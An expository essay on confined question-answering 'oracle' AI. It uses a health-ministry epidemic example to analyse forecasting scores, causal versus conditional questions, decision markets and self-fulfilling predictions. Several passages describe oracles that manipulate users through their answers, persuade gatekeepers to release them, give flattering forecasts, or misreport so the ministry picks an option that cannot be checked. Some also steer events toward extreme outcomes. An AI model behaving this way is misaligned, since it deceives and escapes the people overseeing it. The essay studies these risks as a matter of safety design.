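# Confined question-answering AI as an aid to foresight: how useful and how safe an oracle would be

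## What an oracle is and why people have wanted one

In writing about artificial intelligence, an oracle is a system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. It has no robot arms and no access to other computers. Somebody types a question, the system returns an answer, and people decide what to do about it. Researchers who worry about machines much more intelligent than their makers have discussed the idea since at least the 2000s. Much of what people would want from such a machine is advice, which does not seem to require any power to act.

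Suppose that, in the early weeks of an epidemic, a few hundred people are ill with a new respiratory virus. The health ministry has to decide soon whether to close schools and whether to hire nurses it may never need, so it wants to know if the hospitals will run out of beds in six weeks' time. An oracle would give the ministry a probability, and perhaps the reasoning behind it, but the ministry would still be the one to act.

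### Confined, truthful, disinterested

Discussions of oracles often conflate three properties, though a system can have one without the others. Confinement means that the builders let the system affect the world only through one channel for answers. Truthfulness means that the answers report what the evidence supports, as best the system can determine. Having no stake in the outcome means that nothing in the system's training favours one future over another. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls such a predictor disinterested. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from their institute, LawZero, compares it to a scientist, who tries to predict the world accurately, and contrasts it with an agent, which tries to change the world to get what it wants.

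Any one of these three properties can hold without the other two. Suppose the ministry puts its question about beds to a chatbot that engineers trained on ministers' approval and then sealed in a basement with a single text terminal. Ministers like good news, so the chatbot predicts enough beds whatever the case counts are. It is confined, but it is not truthful and it has a stake in its answer. A hospital logistics program might be truthful, giving its real estimate whenever anyone asks. But if it can move staff and buy ventilators on its own authority, and its training rewarded every fall in deaths, it is not confined and it has a stake. A formula that doubles the case count every week has no stake in anything, but it will eventually predict more patients than the country has people. If the ministry has connected it to the software that closes schools, it is not confined either.

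A system that is confined and truthful can still favour a particular outcome. If a health ministry asks how many hospital beds it will need in an epidemic, the system could truthfully give the likeliest number, the worst case, or the record of a neighbouring country that closed its schools early. If training had rewarded it for school closures, it could choose whichever true answer was most likely to bring them about. This bias is harder to spot than a false answer, because an auditor who checked the answers against the facts would find no errors.

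A truthful oracle can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" for outputs that are calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they accept that an honest predictor may err because it has too little data, bad starting assumptions or too little computing time. Their term covers both truthfulness and having no stake in the outcome. The distinction matters because better evidence can correct an honest mistake but can't remove a stake.

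### Genies, sovereigns and calculators

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts the oracle with the genie, which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and the sovereign, which acts on its own goals. Genies and sovereigns are both agents, systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes. If the ministry told a genie to keep the hospitals from overflowing, it would try to do so by whatever means it found, while a sovereign would act without being told.

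An oracle differs from a tool that only computes. The ministry's existing epidemic model also does nothing except return numbers, but its users wrote the equations and chose what to leave out. An oracle takes a question in ordinary language and has to work out for itself which factors matter, such as school holidays or a nurses' strike that no modeller thought to include.

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on a forum where much of this debate took place, sorts question-answering systems that have no goals by what people ask of them. A predictor gives probabilities for future data, a question-answerer responds to a particular question, and an advisor tells people what they ought to do. Advice requires value judgments. For example, nobody can say whether schools ought to close without weighing lost schooling against lives. According to the page, an advisor is as hard to build as an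 AI that fully shares human values.

People disagree about whether a very capable oracle could avoid being an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that it would need goals, as any other powerful system would. Only a tiny fraction of possible answers are right, so to find them a system has to plan what to find out, choose its methods and perhaps improve its own code. He held that this amounts to pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone calls it one. The LessWrong editors worry that a system with the goal of answering correctly has a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would help it do so.

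Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, at the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, reply in effect that agency comes in degrees. They say it depends on affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and they propose to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Yudkowsky's argument shows that good answers take a great deal of search, but it doesn't by itself show that the search will spread from possible answers to the outside world. A traditional chess program searches millions of positions without trying to get more memory. But chess is a closed game, while an oracle has to model the outside world, where more memory is available.

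### How the idea has fared

LessWrong's editors credit the name "oracle" to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and EA Forum's *Oracle AI* says it "apparently" came from him. An essay excerpted in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* connects the name to the Oracle of Delphi, the priestess who delivered Apollo's wisdom in cryptic verse. By 2008 the proposal was familiar enough that Yudkowsky wrote about people reinventing it.

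Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined oracles at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous, and that even this narrow approach faces considerable difficulties. In his shorter companion paper, Armstrong reviewed the available controls, from physical isolation to shaping the system's motives, and called the exercise "generally discouraging". He still wanted research steered towards oracles because he thought keeping a system contained and accurate was strictly simpler than making a free-acting one safe.

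Armstrong's later work shifted from confining an oracle to examining its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warned in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through the content of their answers. Armstrong also ran a contest on LessWrong that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle.

The AI industry has pursued agents instead of oracles. When the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* described OpenAI and Google investing heavily in agents that make plans and take actions. Bengio said that people could have the benefits of AI without agents. His alternative, the Scientist AI, descends from the oracle. The main difference is that earlier proposals would have contained a superintelligence after it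 was built, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the system in confinement, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences about outcomes at all.

They have published a mathematical argument and a list of requirements, but there is no finished algorithm yet for the stage that separates "someone claimed this" from "this is so". LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. Bengio has since told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero has shifted its research towards shorter-term goals because he now expects things to go wrong sooner than he used to.

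### What an oracle was supposed to buy

In the original case for an oracle, the oracle only predicts what would follow from each choice, and people decide which outcome they want. The ministry can still decide how many weeks of schooling the country should give up to save a life. A sovereign needs some answer to that question built in, and so does a genie that people trust to interpret their wishes. Whoever builds either machine therefore decides the matter for everyone.

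Armstrong argues that groups with opposed values, such as libertarians, communists, nationalists and utilitarians, could agree on what a safe oracle is. They would all describe one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. If any of them built an autonomous AI that it regarded as safe, however, it would have to give the machine most of its own values, and the other groups would object. He roughly estimates the oracle's advantage using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Human values take far longer to describe than staying in a box, so making a general AI safe should be many orders of magnitude harder than making an oracle safe, though he says the calculation need not be taken too literally.

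One reader of *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, a short online version of the argument, pointed out that each faction would want its rival's oracle to refuse certain questions, such as how to engineer a weapon. The reply in the thread was that people still want much the same things from their own oracle. That is fair, but it only shows agreement about how the machine should be designed. It leaves out who owns the oracle, which matters because an oracle gives its owner power.

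The other objection was that "obey my commands" is as short as "answer accurately". The oracle's defender replied that a *safe* genie would have to obey the intentions behind a command, extended to cases its owner never thought of. But "answer accurately" also needs more spelling out, since an answer can be perfectly accurate and no use to the person who asked. So the claim that the lengths differ by many orders of magnitude looks too strong. It is still easier to agree on how to judge an oracle. Two governments that would never agree about closing schools could both judge a forecast of hospital bed demand by whether the hospitals filled up, but they have no such common test for a machine that runs the whole response.

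### Influence through the one open channel

A confined oracle can affect the world only through its answers, but people act on those answers. Armstrong calls persuasion an oracle's most dangerous tool. He cites informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and other people played its gatekeepers, who would each receive $10 for keeping him in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts. We can learn little about machines from five trials with one practised arguer and a trivial stake, but the results do make it hard to believe that a system is harmless because it can only talk.

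The influence need not be hostile. Armstrong also worries that an economy might come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off. One commenter under his post pointed out that anyone who builds an oracle does so to affect the world. A ministry that ignored every answer would be safe from its oracle's influence but would gain nothing from having one, so influence alone cannot be the objection. The problem arises when something in the system's training selects answers for their effects. Confinement therefore leaves much of the risk in place unless the oracle is also disinterested in the effects of its answers.

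### What foresight would add

Societal adaptation means the changes a society makes to its plans, rules and institutions in response to new conditions. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that a society might adapt stably to a safe oracle, even one that did not share human values, by asking it about the consequences of doing certain things and of knowing certain things.

In an epidemic, much of this depends on lead times. A ministry can close schools within days, but training nurses takes months and a new law on sick pay has to go through parliament. Hospital admissions lag behind infections, so a ministry that waits for full wards is reacting to an earlier stage of the epidemic. If extra wards take five weeks to staff, a warning six weeks ahead lets the ministry open them in time, while a warning four weeks ahead leaves it with blunter measures such as closing schools. A false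 alarm leaves nurses idle and makes people less likely to heed the next warning. The ministry therefore needs to know how likely a bed shortage is and how reliable that estimate is.

### Scoring a forecast

It is hard to show that a single probability is wrong. If the oracle gives a 70% chance that beds run out and they do not, its estimate may still have been right. Many forecasts together give a better basis for judging it. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

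Forecasters can be calibrated without being useful. If hospitals overflow in 30% of winters, a forecaster who says 30% every autumn is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help hospitals decide when to hire nurses.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures more than calibration. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the beds run out and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not. The forecaster who says 30% every autumn averages 0.21. A forecaster who can tell risky winters from mild ones, and says 50% for the risky half and 10% for the rest, averages 0.17 if those forecasts are also calibrated.

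The score also removes any reason to exaggerate. If the oracle's real estimate is 70% and it reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 90% to get the ministry's attention, its expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Reporting 50% also gives 0.25. In general, if the oracle's real estimate is p and it reports q, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The oracle controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's real estimate gives the best expected score.

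The algebra assumes that p, the chance of a shortage, stays the same whatever the forecast q is. If the ministry reads a forecast of 70% and hires enough nurses to cut the chance of a shortage to 20%, then p depends on q, and the guarantee no longer applies.

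## Putting a question whose true answer is useful

Even a forecast that nobody reacts to can be worthless if it answers the wrong question. In their 2012 article, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of an oracle that answers a question about an election with a list of atoms. Every entry might be correct, and the list would include the atoms in the ballot papers, but nobody could work out from it who won. They therefore require informative accuracy, which means that an answer must be true and tell people what they wanted to know.

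Giving a useful answer demands more of a system than truthfulness does. To turn a description of atoms into "the governor won by two points", the system has to pick out the facts people care about, such as which names the voters marked, and leave out others, such as how much the ballots weigh. When a health minister asks about beds, it has to interpret "beds" as beds with nurses to staff them.

The article also describes a tension between answering "undetermined" and oversimplifying. Almost every question in ordinary language leaves something open. If the minister asks whether the hospitals will run out of beds, it is unclear whether one full ward on one night would count. An oracle that read the question strictly would correctly answer "undetermined". One that filled the gap itself would answer "no", and the ministry might learn too late that this answer was based on an average of half-empty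 hospitals in the north and overflowing ones in the capital. The oracle can always avoid a penalty by answering "undetermined" if its builders only penalise errors, but it will oversimplify if they reward definite answers.

### Seeing restrictions and imposing them

Some questions are perfectly precise and still mislead the person who asks them. Suppose that half of all epidemics are severe and half are mild. Governments impose restrictions in 80% of the severe ones and 20% of the mild ones. In a severe epidemic, the chance of many deaths is 0.6 without restrictions and 0.4 with them. In a mild one it is 0.1 without and 0.05 with. A thousand epidemics would then look like this:

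| Epidemic | Number | With many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, with restrictions | 400 | 160 |
| Severe, without restrictions | 100 | 60 |
| Mild, with restrictions | 100 | 5 |
| Mild, without restrictions | 400 | 40 |

A minister asks how likely it is that many people will die if there are restrictions. Many people died in 165 of the 500 epidemics with restrictions, so the answer is 0.33. Many died in 100 of the 500 without restrictions, so the answer for those is 0.20. Restrictions lowered the death toll in both severe and mild epidemics, but they look harmful in these figures because governments mostly impose them when an epidemic is already severe.

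The minister asked a conditional question, which is about what to expect given that something happens. She needed an interventional question, which is about what would follow if the ministry made it happen, regardless of the usual reasons for it. If the ministry imposed restrictions in all thousand epidemics, 200 of the severe ones and 25 of the mild ones would have many deaths, a probability of 0.225. If it never imposed them, the figures would be 300 and 50, a probability of 0.35, so restrictions help a good deal.

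The two calculations differ only in how they weight severe and mild epidemics. Writing D for many deaths, R for restrictions and do(R) for imposing them:

P(D given R) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.33

P(D given do(R)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.225

The conditional answer uses the share of severe epidemics among those with restrictions, while the interventional answer uses the share among all epidemics. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that intervening on a variable replaces whatever normally determines it with a fixed value and leaves every other process unchanged. The effect is then an average over the natural distribution of the variable's usual causes, which here means severity.

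Both pairs of numbers are true, but they are useful to different people. A hospital director who knows nothing about the virus and hears that the government has imposed restrictions should put the chance of many deaths at 33%. The minister deciding whether to impose them should compare 22.5% with 35%. An auditor checking the oracle's calibration would find no fault with the 33%, so no test of accuracy would reveal that the minister had asked the wrong question.

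Often the minister would rather ask about a rule than about a single act. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) discusses such questions, for example about changing how the dose of aspirin depends on the severity of a headache. In the epidemic example, the governments' present habits lead to many deaths in 265 of every thousand epidemics. Restrictions in every severe epidemic and no mild one would lower that to 250, and restrictions in all epidemics would lower it to 225. Extending restrictions from severe epidemics to all of them therefore means 25 fewer epidemics with many deaths and 500 more with restrictions. The minister needs these figures to weigh that choice, though no oracle can tell her whether it is worth it.

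Unlike the conditional answer, the interventional one depends on an assumption about what affects both restrictions and deaths. The calculation assumed that only severity does. If governments with weak hospitals also restrict sooner, the oracle has to average over hospital quality as well. But it must not adjust for how full the wards are, because restrictions save lives partly by keeping wards from filling up, and the adjustment would leave out that part of the benefit. The minister should therefore ask which causes the oracle has taken into account.

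### The dispute over decision markets

People who want to govern with betting markets have argued about this mistake for years. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, and the price estimates the event's probability. A decision market runs one such market for each option and refunds the bets on options that aren't chosen. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed choosing policies by these prices, a system he calls futarchy. Open Philanthropy's (2014) published notes of a conversation with him give the example of an aid organisation that runs markets on how far each project would reduce deaths, then funds the projects predicted to reduce them most.

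The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these prices answer the conditional question. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives an example from a real market in 2022. Traders put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and the prices implied 5.4% if it did not. Traders may have expected a no-fly zone to make NATO and Russian planes clash. But they might equally have thought that declaring one would reveal how aggressive NATO's leaders were, and that such leaders would take other risks too. Either belief would produce the same prices, but only the first is a reason against the no-fly zone.

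Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that this is rare and happens only when the people deciding use information that the prices don't reflect. The epidemic example supports his claim about information. Once everyone knows that the epidemic is severe, the conditional and interventional answers agree, at 0.4 with restrictions and 0.6 without. To get that information into the prices, Hanson would let insiders trade and would announce clearly when the decision is due. The equivalent for an oracle is to give it everything the ministry knows before asking.

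Information that may arrive between the forecast and the decision can distort the forecast. Dynomight imagines two coins, of which the organisers will flip only the one whose contracts cost more. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that this is heads. Coin A is the better bet, but traders should pay more for coin B. If somebody finds out that coin B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organisers don't flip it and the traders get their money back, so they lose only if nobody finds out in time. When Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment, traders priced coin B far above coin A. A day before the market closed, he revealed which kind of coin it was, and the prices were right by the close.

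In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias arises when new information arrives after the market sets a price but before the decision, and that organisers can avoid this. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a market before each possible decision date and include "wait" among the options. A ministry can do the same with an oracle with almost no effort.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the problem remains even when the market itself decides. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Traders who each know a little about the economy might reason that a market would approve the bull only in good times. Contracts that pay out if the bull goes ahead are then worth more, so the market approves it. A bailout has the opposite problem, because approving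 one suggests that a crisis is coming. The essay's practical evidence is thin. It cites Ford's internal markets on new car features, where traders overrated the weaker ideas, but Ford may have cancelled some of those markets instead of paying them out.

Dynomight is right about what the prices mean, and Hanson is right that shared information closes the gap. Whether the gap is rare depends on the decision. Hanson's argument fits emergency policy badly, because governments take drastic steps when they privately fear the worst.

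### Paying for a causal answer

The standard remedy is to make some decisions at random, so that the choice gives no information about anything else. Suppose governments decide on restrictions by coin toss in 5% of epidemics and decide as before in the rest. If the oracle then reports on all epidemics together, its conditional answers only move from 33% and 20% to about 32% and 21%. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* correctly makes this criticism in general terms. But if the oracle reports only on the epidemics where a coin toss decided the restrictions, its answers are 22.5% and 35%, which are the interventional answers. Dynomight's version works this way. The organiser rolls a twenty-sided die, and bets count only if it shows 20, in which case a coin toss makes the decision.

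Hanson prefers to reject at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, because he thinks this does much less harm than making changes nobody wanted. In the epidemic example, governments would drop restrictions in 25 of the 500 cases where they had meant to impose them. Half of those 25 would have many deaths, compared with 33% of the cases where restrictions went ahead. That comparison is fair, but only for epidemics in which governments want restrictions. Dropping the restrictions would also lead to about four more epidemics with many deaths in every thousand. Dynomight recommends randomising in general, but hopes that NATO won't do it with no-fly zones.

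Randomising also addresses an incentive problem. Suppose an oracle is given a Brier score, where lower is better, for its forecast about whichever option the ministry takes. It estimates a 50% chance that the hospitals cope if the schools close and a 10% chance if only the bars close. With honest forecasts, its expected score is 0.25 if the ministry closes the schools and 0.09 if it closes the bars. The oracle would therefore gain by reporting only a 5% chance for closing the schools, because the ministry would then close the bars and nobody could test the 5% forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, attribute the problem to a decision maker being able to check only the predictions about the chosen action.

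Researchers in their field address this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. If the ministry takes the worse-looking option 5% of the time, the score for that option's forecast is multiplied by twenty when it does. Each forecast then contributes the same amount on average, whichever option the ministry favours, so the oracle gains nothing by steering the choice. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes such a design for choosing which scientific studies to repeat. The drawback is that the ministry must sometimes do what it expects to be worse. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, add that choosing the worse-looking option less often makes the rewards more erratic and the worst-case losses larger.

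Wang and Pfeiffer would instead score forecasts against a proxy, which is evidence that is correlated with the outcome but doesn't depend on the decision. For example, the ministry could run trial closures in ten towns and keep the results sealed until the oracle has forecast them. It would score the oracle on those results and then be free to take whichever option looks best. This avoids choosing policy at random, but the score is useful only to the extent that the ten towns represent the country. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists several other ways around the problem, including compensation for the adviser and competition between advisers.

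An oracle has an advantage over a market here because a ministry can ask it directly what effect each option would have, whereas traders have to bet on something that somebody will later observe. The ministry still can't observe what would have happened under the options it rejected, so random decisions and sealed trials remain useful for checking the oracle's answers, even if the oracle has no reason to mislead.

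### Asking for the wrong thing

Even a correct answer to an interventional question can produce an appalling plan. In a LessWrong thread, a commenter imagined asking an oracle how to reduce the number of future human deaths as far as possible. The oracle replies with a gene sequence and tells the user to insert it into their DNA. The commenter asked whether readers would do it, and whether they would trust everyone else not to.

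Other people in the thread worked out that the best answer, by the question's measure, would be to end the human race. Everyone now alive will die once, whatever happens, so the number of future deaths is the present population plus everyone born from now on. Medicine can postpone deaths, but only preventing births can reduce that total. Somebody suggested a loophole that would reduce it even further, which was to alter people so that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens* and their deaths would not be human deaths.

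The person asking presumably wanted people to live longer and healthier lives, and used deaths as a proxy. Such proxies work reasonably well when people choose among ordinary policies, because vaccines and seat belts both reduce deaths and improve lives. They fail when a capable system searches every possible plan for the best score, because the proxy and the real goal diverge in the most extreme plans. In the epidemic, a ministry that asked how to minimise recorded deaths from the virus might be told to stop testing for it.

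Follow-up questions help with this. A user who asks what the gene sequence does will probably not use it. Another LessWrong discussion, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, recommends asking for evidence along with the answer. But follow-ups only reveal what someone thinks to ask about, and the oracle that proposed the plan also answers the follow-ups. In one reply to the gene example, a hypothetical user asks how to carry out the plan. The oracle says to email the sequence to a university lab along with a strangely persuasive argument, which the user then reads.

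A general question about side effects raises the problem of informative accuracy again. Closing schools changes almost everything a little, from bus timetables to the price of lunch boxes, so the oracle has to decide which effects the ministry would care about. One contributor to the discussion of safe questions proposed letting an oracle use at most 100 kilowatt-hours to answer. Others replied that almost any action influences far more energy than that, so the limit means little unless someone specifies which effects count. The ministry can get a more useful answer by listing the effects it cares about (lost schooling, suicides, unpaid rent) and asking for a numerical estimate of each. It can then ask an open question about any large effects the list missed.

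Comparing options protects people more than either kind of follow-up, because they search for plans themselves instead of leaving the search to the oracle. If they write down three plans they understand, and the oracle predicts deaths and lost school days under each, a badly chosen measure can at worst lead them to the wrong one of the three. The drawback is that they never hear about a fourth plan that nobody thought of. They can ask the oracle for suggestions, but they should then treat each one as a new option and question it on every outcome.

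Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, draw a similar distinction between two ways of using experts. A decision maker can ask for the likely effects of every action, or can ask one expert to recommend an action. Asking for a recommendation requires an expert whose incentives match the decision maker's. With an oracle, it is better to ask for predicted effects when there are few enough options to list. This leaves the value judgment to the minister, though a slanted selection of effects could still mislead her.

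### Drafting the question

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that we can judge how well people decided only if they knew the actions open to them, the rule for scoring the result, and background information about how the data arise. A question to an oracle needs to include much the same information. The ministry can build the question in the following order.

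1. Write down the decision, who will make it and on what date. "What about the schools?" is not yet a decision. "On 9 March the minister will decide whether to close schools" is. If new information could arrive before that date, ask again just before it.

2. List the options, including doing nothing and waiting. Describe each as something the ministry does, whatever its reasons, and attach everything it knows about the epidemic. Let the consequences run their course. If nurses would stay at home to look after their children, that belongs in the answer.

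3. Choose several outcomes, and for each one imagine the worst way of improving it. If that way is absurd or cruel, add an outcome that would expose it. Deaths from all causes, for example, can't be improved by testing fewer people for the virus.

4. Fix the horizon. Bed shortages may show within six weeks, but the harm from lost schooling takes years, and a six-week question would leave it out altogether.

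5. Say what would count as a wrong answer. That means naming the records that will settle the matter and the threshold that counts, and saying what the oracle should do if the question is still unclear.

The ministry's first attempt was "Will the hospitals cope if we close the schools?" After these steps it might read:

> On 9 March the ministry will do one of four things: close all schools for four weeks, close secondary schools only, leave schools open, or leave them open and decide again on 23 March. For each option, suppose the ministry takes it regardless of its reasons. Using the attached data, give the probability that the national bed register shows some region with no free staffed intensive-care bed for three days running before 20 April. Also estimate all-cause deaths and school days lost by 30 September. State which factors that affect both closures and deaths you have allowed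 for. If an unstated detail would change any probability by more than ten points, name it and answer for each case.

Under the last sentence, the oracle can't answer "undetermined" just because something is vague, but it also can't oversimplify by hiding vagueness that matters. The draft assumes that the answers won't change how people behave, but in an epidemic they may well do so.

The fifth step is the hardest, because one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, and the ministry will try only one of the four options. The ministry can test the answer earlier by asking for intermediate predictions, such as how far hospital admissions should have fallen two weeks after the schools close. If admissions haven't fallen by then, the ministry has reason to doubt the rest of the answer while it can still change the policy.

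## When the answer changes what it predicts

A question is performative if its answer, once people read it, changes the event it is about. For example, if the ministry responds to a 70% forecast of a bed shortage by hiring nurses, and the beds then last, a newspaper may conclude that the oracle was wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a forecast about the spread of a disease leads to drastic public health measures and then looks mistaken, largely because of them.

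Unlike the bed forecast, some forecasts help to bring about what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A track record is a poor guide to accuracy in both cases. The oracle that helped to prevent a bed shortage looks less accurate than it was, and the bank's model looks more accurate. People would constantly ask an oracle such questions, because they consult it in order to act on its answers.

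### The older debate

Economists and philosophers argued about how forecasts change what they predict long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the argument back to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in his thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can make themselves false. For example, if an official forecast predicts high wheat prices, farmers plant more wheat and the price falls. If the forecaster allows for this and predicts a low price instead, farmers plant less and the price rises. Each correction changes what farmers plant again, so it can seem that no published forecast could come true.

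In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In a 1957 book, Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. This influence is also a problem for scientists, who test theories by their predictions. If people react to a prediction, a false theory may pass its test and a true one may fail.

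Two papers from 1954 argued against the claim that a public forecast cannot be correct if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which might draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their shared argument. The resulting price p is a function of the published forecast P, written p = R(P). If R is continuous and the price stays within limits, R returns at least one forecast unchanged. The forecaster can publish that number, and it will still be right after everyone reacts to it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private forecast, one that nobody hears.

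### Answers that are still true after people read them

The same argument works for probabilities. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces p. An answer p is self-consistent if f(p) = p.

Suppose the ministry hires no nurses if the oracle forecasts a 20% or lower chance of a bed shortage, which leaves the actual chance at 70%. If the forecast is 70% or higher, the ministry hires every nurse it can find, which cuts the chance to 20%. In between, each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the actual chance by one point, so f(p) = 0.9 − p. Forecasts of 20% and 70% are therefore inaccurate, but if the oracle announces 45%, the ministry hires a moderate number of nurses and the chance is 45%, as forecast.

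A continuous f always has such a point because the gap f(p) − p must be zero somewhere. Since f(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If f has no jumps, the gap has none either, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to several dimensions.

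Continuity matters in practice because many institutions act on thresholds. Suppose the ministry hires everyone it can if the forecast is 50% or more and nobody otherwise. Then any forecast of at least 50% makes the chance 20%, and any lower forecast makes it 70%, so no forecast is self-consistent. The ministry could make a self-consistent forecast possible again by hiring in proportion to the forecast. In Simon's case, an electorate's reaction can't be strictly continuous, since votes come in whole numbers, but with millions of voters the steps are too small to matter.

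The proofs show only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know R, and Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If the ministry trusts the oracle only enough to do half as much hiring at each forecast, the self-consistent answer rises from 45% to about 53%. He also cites Rothschild's 1964 extension of the model to farm prices that swing from season to season, in which the price never settled when the public forecast was imperfect. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

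### When several answers are self-consistent

The bed forecast has only one self-consistent answer because f falls as p rises, and a falling curve can cross the line f(p) = p only once. If f rises, it can cross the line several times. Palacio-Vera explains the difference with two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Forecasts tend to be self-defeating among hermits and self-fulfilling among trackers.

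Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example of the second kind. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A confident answer brings in money and makes everyone work harder, while a bleak one does the reverse. He writes the chance of success after the oracle announces p as

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

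The added term is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of those answers is self-consistent. The 80% answer is unstable. If the oracle announces slightly less than 80%, the chance of success turns out slightly lower than announced, and an oracle that kept correcting its answer would end up at 10%. If it started slightly above 80%, it would end up at 90%.

Telling the truth doesn't settle which number the oracle should announce, because all three would be true. But the company probably fails after one and probably succeeds after the others. Rubi and Johannes make the same point in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* about a trusted oracle that predicts the stock market, where people buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall. One could ask the oracle to choose whichever prediction is better for humanity, but it would then need good values, and people wanted an oracle partly to avoid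 having to build those in.

### What a scoring rule rewards

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules makes this assumption. The startup example shows what happens when the assumption fails. This table applies the Brier score, where lower is better, to Heitzig's reaction function.

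| Announced chance | Chance of success afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The self-consistent answers of 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.09, where lower is better. If the oracle announces 0% instead, investors lose confidence and the chance of success drops to 5%. The announcement is false, but its expected score is only 0.05. Announcing 100% gives the same expected score. An oracle that only tried to improve its score would therefore misreport, and it would have no reason to prefer making the company succeed over ruining it.

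If the oracle announces q, its expected score is now (q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)). When forecasts have no influence, the oracle controls only the first term, its inaccuracy. Here it can also shrink the second term by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1, and it will accept some inaccuracy to do so. Rubi and Johannes worry about what a very capable oracle might do, since the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

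The incentive to misreport remains even when there is only one self-consistent answer. If f is smooth and the best report q lies strictly between 0 and 1, calculus gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − ½),

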